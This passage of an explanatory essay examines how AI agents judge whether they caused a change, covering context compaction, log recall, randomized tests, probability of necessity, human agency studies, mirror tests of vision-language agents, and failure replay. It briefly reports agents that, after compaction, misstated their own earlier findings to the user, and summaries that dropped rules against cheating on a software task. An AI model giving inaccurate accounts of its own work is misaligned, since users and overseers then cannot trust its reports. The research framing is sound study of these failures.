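That low score may exaggerate the loss. Factory graded answers to four kinds of question, only one of which asked directly about files. Answers to the file questions scored 3.6 overall with Factory's method and 2.8 with OpenAI's. None of these scores can be converted into a value of *R*, and newer models may summarise better.

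An incomplete action log matters less for finishing a task than for working out who did what, because the environment keeps the effects of earlier work. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, compressed its history to a tenth of its length partway through, and let it continue. The agent solved 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve models that wrote the summaries, and 68.5% with the best model. It had only as many actions left as the original run had needed, so an agent with its full history might sometimes have failed too.

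On coding tasks, agents did surprisingly well with no history. Given a repository three quarters of the way through the work, they solved 72% of the tasks, against 16% when they started from the original repository with the same number of actions. They could infer from the half-finished code what remained to be done, but not who had written it. But failed runs in which the summary omitted something critical were 18 percentage points more likely than other failed runs to repeat finished work.

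Repeated compaction makes matters worse. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever one compaction discards never reaches the model again in that session. If each compaction keeps 90% of the action entries from before it, recall for an old action falls with every pass:

| Compactions since the action | Log recall | P(own), no entry and prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 29% |
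| 10 | 0.35 | 40% |

An agent that uses one recall figure for its whole history will therefore be most overconfident about its oldest actions. Salle and colleagues found that omissions of rules also accumulate. Of three rules against cheating in a software task, the first summary left out 0.9 on average and the tenth left out 1.9. When they triggered compaction early, runs with OpenAI's models averaged 15 to 28 compactions. An agent also can't easily learn its recall from experience, because summaries vary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that compaction removes 90% to 99% of the text and that the model may keep different things from one run to the next.

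### An agent that forgot its own decision

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a recorded session in which an agent had to remove stray line breaks from text copied out of a terminal program. The agent worked out in its reasoning that it could intercept the program's copy function, and decided to do so. Before it had written any of the code, compaction shortened its history and left out all of that reasoning. The agent then told the user that the interception was impossible and built a workaround.

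Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before the compaction. The agent carried out its original plan in all 15 runs without compaction, in 13 of 35 with the program's standard summary, and in 12 of 35 with a popular add-on. It did so in 24 of 35 with Woolford's own method, which keeps a short record of each tool call and everything the agent wrote outside its reasoning. This is a single case, and one of the researchers designed the compaction method that did best, but they registered the tests in advance and graders didn't know which method each run had used.

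The model that wrote the standard summaries had no access to the agent's reasoning. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that the interception couldn't work, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no public method existed.

The add-on produced the opposite error. One agent recovered part of its old history and concluded that something it had verified had "never actually been verified". It treated a missing entry as proof that it had not acted, as though its log recall were 1.

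Warnings about the gaps changed what agents looked for. Under Woolford's method, agents received guidance on what kinds of material were missing, and eight of their 37 searches of the old history concerned earlier designs or decisions, compared with none of 37 without the guidance. The guidance had less effect on whether agents kept to the plan. They did so in 24 runs with it and 20 of 35 without it, a difference that could be chance.

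### Three human comparisons

Woolford and Suzuki compare the agents that adopted the summary's verdict to people in experiments on choice blindness, where a researcher secretly swaps the option a participant chose for the one they rejected. Most participants don't notice, and go on to justify a choice they never made. Like these participants, the agents accepted a false record of their own decision and reasoned from it. However, the agents were told that the program had replaced the history with a summary, and most of them knew they were reading one. A closer parallel would be text secretly inserted into a model's own turn, which models detect only some of the time.

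Delusions of control look more like the effect of a missing log entry, since the patient attributes their own movement to an outside force. But the patient feels the arm move, whereas a software agent that finds an unexplained change observes only the result. If the agent attributes the change to someone else because it overestimates its log's recall, it may be reasoning correctly from a wrong estimate. It should revise its answer when it learns the true recall, while a delusion typically persists despite such evidence.

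Patients with anarchic hand know whose hand moved and deny only that they meant to move it. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is a log that contains a command but not the reasoning behind it. The agent can tell that it issued the command but not why, and may wonder whether it was a mistake. It has attributed the command correctly, so logging more commands without their reasons wouldn't help.

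The comparisons help sort errors by direction, but they aren't evidence that a gap in a text file and a brain lesion cause errors through the same mechanism.

### Why more entries can't settle the question

An agent might hope to learn its prior and its recall by reviewing many past changes. Suppose it reviews 1,000 and finds matching entries for 360. The expected share of changes with entries is

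*m* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

A prior of 0.5 with a recall of 0.7 gives 0.36, and so does a prior of 0.9 with a recall of about 0.4:

| Changes out of 1,000 | Prior 0.5, recall 0.7 | Prior 0.9, recall 0.398 |
|---|---|---|
| Own, with an entry | 350 | 358 |
| External, with a coincidental entry | 10 | 2 |
| **All with an entry** | **360** | **360** |
| Own, without an entry | 150 | 542 |
| External, without an entry | 490 | 98 |
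| **All without an entry** | **640** | **640** |
| Unlogged changes that are the agent's own | 23% | 85% |

The agent can observe only the two totals in bold, which are the same in both columns, even though it caused less than a quarter of the unlogged changes in one case and most of them in the other. Reviewing a million changes would make the 36% estimate more precise, but both explanations would still fit the data equally well.

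These aren't the only two that fit. Solving the equation above for *pR* and substituting it into the first formula gives

P(own | no entry) = [*p* − *m* + (1 − *p*)*c*] / (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.36, every prior *p* from about 0.35 to 1 fits the data for some recall *R*, and across this range the probability runs from 0 to 1. The share of changes with log entries therefore doesn't limit the probability. An agent that reports a definite figure is relying on an assumption about *p* or *R*.

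*KVMem* (2026) notes that two different histories can produce the same summary because compaction discards information. If the agent edited a file in one history and a user edited it in the other, the agent can't tell from that summary who made the edit.

Other information can settle the question. Some programs, such as Claude Code, store the full transcript outside the model's context. Comparing it with the agent's summary would measure *R* directly, at least for the commands in the transcript. The agent could also examine the unlogged changes. In the earlier example, 90% of the tidying command's changes affected only spacing, compared with 10% of other people's. If all the agent's unlogged actions were tidying commands, spacing-only changes would make up about 29% of the unlogged changes in the first column of the table and about 78% in the second.

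An agent with an incomplete action log can use the traces its logged actions leave to recognize the effects of its unlogged ones, but only if both leave the same traces and external changes look different. Unlogged actions can leave different traces if the log misses some kinds of action more often than others, and changes made by another copy of the agent may look like the agent's own. To tell its own effects from the copy's, the agent needs a better record or has to act again and see what changes.

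## Acting again to test what caused a change

An agent can test whether it caused a change by acting at some times, holding back at others and comparing what happens, whereas an observer of flashes and beeps has to work with whatever signals arrive. Testing this way helps most when something the agent can't see influences both its behaviour and the change it wants to explain.

Suppose a coding agent tends to run a clean-up command when a project is busy. Half of all periods are busy. Colleagues change a settings file in 80% of busy periods and 20% of quiet ones, and the command never touches it. If the agent runs the command in 90% of busy periods and 10% of quiet ones, the file changes this often:

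with the command: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

without the command: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

The command seems to make a change far more likely, and a longer history would only make the wrong figure more precise.

Now the agent tosses a coin at the start of each period and runs the command only on heads. The coin doesn't depend on how busy the project is, so about half the periods are busy both with and without the command, and the file changes about half the time in both groups. The coin also balances every other hidden cause on average, including those nobody has thought of. In intervention notation, tossing the coin makes P(change | command) equal to P(change | do(command)).

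A language model should use a random-number program to decide when to act. If it picks "at random" itself, its choice may depend on what it has just read, which may include signs of how busy the project is. Two copies of an agent also need different random numbers, because copies that always act in the same periods can't separate their effects.

### How many of the changes needed the action

Say the agent runs such a test over 200 periods. The file changes in 60 of the 100 periods with the command and in 20 of the 100 without it. The average effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.52.

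The agent may also want to know whether a particular one of those 60 changes would have happened anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation* (first published in 2000), study the *probability of necessity*, or PN. This is the probability that a change would not have occurred without the action, given that both did occur. Write *x* for the action, *x*′ for its absence and *y* for the change. If chance decides when the agent acts, and the action makes the change more common,

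[P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x*′)] / P(*y* | *x*) ≤ PN ≤ min{P(*y* | *x*), 1 − P(*y* | *x*′)} / P(*y* | *x*).

Here the lower bound is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or two thirds, and the upper bound is 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. To see where the range comes from, sort every 100 periods by what the file would do in each case:

| What the file would do | Periods, PN = 2/3 | Periods, PN = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change with or without the command | 20 | 0 |
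| Change only with the command | 40 | 60 |
| Change only without the command | 0 | 20 |
| Not change either way | 40 | 20 |

Both columns show 60 changes with the command and 20 without it, so more trials can't distinguish them, just as more log entries couldn't distinguish the own-action prior from log recall.

The lower bound is exact if the command never prevents a change that would otherwise have happened. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, or "no prevention". It sets the third row to zero, which leaves only the first column. The assumption may be false here, for example if the command locks the file while it runs and blocks a colleague's edit.

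Most changes that an agent has to explain come from ordinary work, where no coin decided when it acted. Tian and Pearl also give bounds that combine an experiment with such a history. The lower one is

PN ≥ [P(*y*) − P(*y* | do(*x*′))] / P(*x*, *y*),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the agent chose to run the command in half of its ordinary periods, and the file changed in 70% of those and 10% of the rest. Treating this history as an experiment would give a lower bound of 1 − 0.1/0.7, or 0.86. But the file changed in 40% of all periods, and 35% had both the command and a change. With the rate of 0.2 from the experiment, the bound is (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.35, or only 0.57. The agent had tended to run the command when the file was likely to change anyway.

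*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens these bounds by using partial knowledge of what causes what. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends them to ordered outcomes, such as no, slight or severe damage.

An action can also be an actual cause of an outcome without being necessary for it. In the earlier example of the scheduled job, the agent's command caused the deletion but wasn't necessary for it.

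### Moving to find out what one controls

People run informal experiments of this kind when they don't know what they control. In *Prediction error and regularity detection underlie two dissociable mechanisms* (Wen and Haggard, 2019), participants moved a computer mouse while three dots moved on a screen, then picked the dot they felt they controlled. Two dots followed recorded movements. The third followed the mouse, but the computer either rotated the movement by a fixed angle or mixed it with a recording.

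Wen and Haggard chose the strengths of the two disturbances so that they impaired a simple reaching task equally, which suggests that they caused prediction errors of similar size. Yet rotation affected people's ability to find their dot much less than mixing did.

A comparator that used only the size of the error would do about equally well in both cases. But under a fixed rotation the dot still turns whenever the hand turns, and a person can notice this without being able to predict where the dot will go. One way to measure such regularity is to take the angle θₜ between the directions of the hand and the dot at each of *n* moments and calculate

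*R* = |(1/*n*) Σₜ exp(*i*θₜ)|.

This is 1 for any fixed rotation, because the angle never varies, and close to 0 for an unrelated dot. Wen and Haggard suggest that people monitor regularities as well as prediction errors. Monitoring regularities would help them with an unfamiliar device, for which they have no forward model yet.

*Developmental changes in action-outcome regularity perceptual sensitivity* (Nobusako, Wen and colleagues, 2022) used a similar task with 200 children aged 5 to 16, who moved a finger freely on a touchpad for 10 seconds. All three dots started, stopped and changed speed with the finger, so the children could tell which one they controlled only from the dots' directions. At "70% control", the computer calculated the target's direction as 0.7 times the finger's angle plus 0.3 times a recorded angle.

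On average, the children needed about 58% control to pick the right dot two thirds of the time. The average for 5- and 6-year-olds was just over 100%, so at least some of them would have missed that standard even with full control. Nobusako and colleagues cite earlier work in which adults' accuracy improved when they had more than about 50% control.

The movements people choose matter too. Someone who chased one of the recorded dots would create a regular relation between hand and dot without controlling the dot, so it is better to move unpredictably. In *Control over self and others' face* (Wen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used their own head and facial movements to animate a picture of either their own face or the experimenter's. They moved more, and in more varied ways, with the experimenter's face. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that people explore when they don't assume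 they are in control. People may also have moved more because they found the experimenter's face more fun to animate.

In another experiment, Perrykkad, Lawson and colleagues (2020) found that a behavioural measure of prediction error fell faster when participants reported agency (*The Effect of Uncertainty on Prediction Error in the Action-Perception Loop*). This fits the idea that people establish control by acting, but it doesn't show whether the falling error led participants to report agency.

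### Disconnecting a small network's actions

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied an artificial system small enough to take apart. A recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next, receives a signal with four channels and predicts its next value. The network's action *a* adds 2*a* to the first channel and leaves the others alone. Two predictors read the same internal state, but only one also receives the action. Ye defines *agency gain* as the difference between their squared errors:

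agency gain = error without the action − error with the action.

For ideal predictors, the agency gain is 2², or 4, times the variance of the part of the action that the internal state doesn't predict. An agent that always does the same thing therefore has no agency gain, however large its effect, because the uninformed predictor learns to predict that effect.

Ye ran into this problem when training the network's actions directly to increase agency gain. The network settled on a nearly constant action, and the gain disappeared. In a method that worked better, the network compared four possible actions at each step and took the one for which the two predictors' outputs differed most. This kept the actions varied, and knowing them removed an average of 84% of the prediction error across five runs.

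Ye also disconnected the action in two ways. In one test, the action still changed the signal, but the predictor received a zero instead of the action. The error rose to 17.32 times its normal level in the main run, so the predictor relied on knowing the action. But the size of the rise is a poor measure of agency, because the error rose by a factor of up to about 140 in networks stuck on a constant action, where the predictor had come to depend on that constant.

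The other test used a simpler version of the network and removed the action from the world, so the signal no longer contained the action's effect. Over 2,000 steps, the network's accuracy recovered to 74.8% of its earlier level. A control network, whose actions were noise with matching statistics but no link to its internal state, recovered to 57.2%. The comparison suggests the link between state and action mattered, not just the change in the signal. But both figures come from a single run, as do most of Ye's results.

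The predictor in the first test also receives each action already paired with its effect. A coding agent has a harder task because it must work out which of many earlier commands caused a change.

### Agents in front of a mirror

An agent could recognise itself in a mirror by moving and seeing which reflection moves too. In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each agent controlled a robot in a simulated room and saw what the robot saw, but not the robot's body. It had to work out the robot's colour and go to whichever of three cubes matched. It could move forward or back, turn 30 degrees or finish, within a limit of 100 steps.

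In the basic condition, an unlabelled mirror showed the robot's colour. In other conditions, the researchers removed the mirror, kept it but gave the agent a false statement about its own colour, or added one to six other robots. Each of the eight models had 21 runs per condition. The table shows how often they chose the right cube. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false statement | Mirror and other robots |
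|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 52% | 14% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 57% | 10% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 5% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 10% | 33% | 38% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 0% | 24% | 33% |

Removing the mirror lowered every model's score, so most of them used the reflection. Many scores without it were below a third, partly because agents often ran out of steps before choosing. Sonnet 4.6 was right in 11 of 21 runs without a mirror. Guessing would average seven, but with eight models tested, luck could explain one result like that. Sonnet 4.6 also named a body colour in every one of those runs, without evidence. The prompt may have encouraged such guesses, because it included an instruction to use "mirror evidence" even when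 there was no mirror.

The false statement was a single line at the start of the instructions, such as "You are a red robot." Sonnet 4.6 had the mirror in view at some point in every run, yet its score fell from 90% to 14%. In Bayesian terms, it gave the statement so much weight that the reflection had little effect on its conclusion. The agent could have checked the statement, although trusting instructions is usually sensible. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated its true colour at some point in 95% of these runs, but went to the matching cube in only 33%.

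The condition with other robots comes closest to a test of agency, since the agent's own reflection is the one that moves when it does. But Ziliotto and colleagues scored only the choice of cube. An agent could choose correctly by chance, by picking the most prominent reflection, or by following another robot of the same colour. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 71% doesn't show that it used its own movements as a test. Today's best models are newer than those tested and may do better.

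### Replaying a failure with one part changed

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled replay to find the causes of real failures by a customer-service agent for food delivery. The cause may be the agent's model, the written policy, the prompt, a tool or the system that judged the conversation. Where feasible, the system replays the failed conversation while varying the model, the policy and prompt, or the tools independently. If it can't isolate one cause, it labels the failure as having several causes or an unknown cause. An external AI model makes these judgements, so the agent isn't testing itself.

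Replay has to allow for joint and redundant causes. In this invented example, a failure appears after a company has changed both a policy and a tool. The figures show how often the conversation fails on replay:

| Policy | Tool | Joint cause | Redundant causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 5% | 5% |
| New | Old | 5% | 90% |
| Old | New | 5% | 90% |
| New | New | 90% | 90% |

With a joint cause, restoring either the old policy or the old tool fixes the problem, so each looks responsible on its own. When the causes are redundant, the problem remains until both are restored, so someone who only tries them one at a time will conclude that neither caused it. Each combination also needs several replays, because a language model may respond differently each time.

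Jiang and colleagues leave "unknown" failures out of training and use only those they attribute to the model, so that it doesn't learn to work around a broken tool. Over five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. They compared different ways of training on the corrected decisions but didn't compare attribution with and without replay, so it's unclear how much replay contributed.

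### What a new test can't recover

A test shows what a kind of action does. It bears on who performed a past action only indirectly. Suppose an agent can't remember whether it ran the clean-up command before the settings file changed, and gives this a probability of 0.5. If the rates from the coin-toss test apply, the change itself is evidence that it did:

P(ran command | change) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

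Multiplying by the bounds on PN gives a probability between 0.5 and 0.75 that the agent ran the command and that the change wouldn't have happened without it. But if the agent knows that either it or another copy ran the command, the test doesn't help. The command has the same effect whoever runs it, so the likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 0.5.

Repeating the action can also give the wrong answer if the environment has changed. An agent that reruns a tidying command on a file it has already tidied will see no change, and might conclude that the command never altered the file. It would have to restore the old version before rerunning the command. An action's effects can also last into periods when the agent doesn't act. If a command leaves a background process running, later periods without the command are no longer a fair comparison.

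Some actions, such as deleting a customer's records or sending a payment, are too harmful to repeat just to test whether they caused a problem. The agent can experiment on a copy of the system instead, but the copy may lack the colleagues and scheduled jobs that could also have caused the problem. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues can't experiment freely on real customers.

### Attaching an identifier to each action

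With better records, an agent can check directly who made a change. The program that carries out an agent's commands could give each command a unique identifier and attach it to every file version or database row that the command changes. An agent that finds an unexpected change could then look up who issued the command, without comparing times or writing styles. The identifier stays with the change, so it remains available even if compaction removes the command from the agent's context.

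Jiang and colleagues do something similar for decisions. They locate the agent's first mistake by the identity of the request and the exact output in the log, not by its position in the conversation. They set the case aside if these don't identify a single decision.

Identifiers are most useful when several copies of an agent share a log. In the earlier example of two copies writing to one log, the probability that a matching entry marks the agent's own change was 0.66. Identifiers that also name the session would raise it to nearly 1. Missing identifiers cause the same problem as missing log entries.

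In a small demonstration, Ye's network could allow for its own actions when predicting the signal, but its internal state retained little information about them afterwards. A simple classifier that read this state recognised only 12.3% of the moments just after the network had acted. Making the actions stronger added 1.9 percentage points. When Ye gave the network a simple record as an extra input, a fading average of the size of its recent actions, the figure rose to 56.5%.

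An agent can also test its records. It could make 100 deliberate changes in a spare folder, keep a separate list of them, and count how many are still in its log after the usual summaries. If 70 are, its log recall is about 0.7. In the earlier example, 36% of all changes had a matching entry and 2% of external changes matched by coincidence, so the own-action prior is

*p* = (0.36 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.5.

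Reviewing past changes couldn't distinguish this answer from a prior of 0.9. But the test changes have to resemble real ones, because harmless edits in a spare folder won't reveal that the log tends to lose commands that crash.

Even a complete set of identifiers doesn't show whether a change would have happened anyway. Identifiers also can't be used to trace indirect effects unless they are passed along. For example, if a background program reformats a file the agent saved, that change can be traced to the agent only if the program passes on the agent's identifier.
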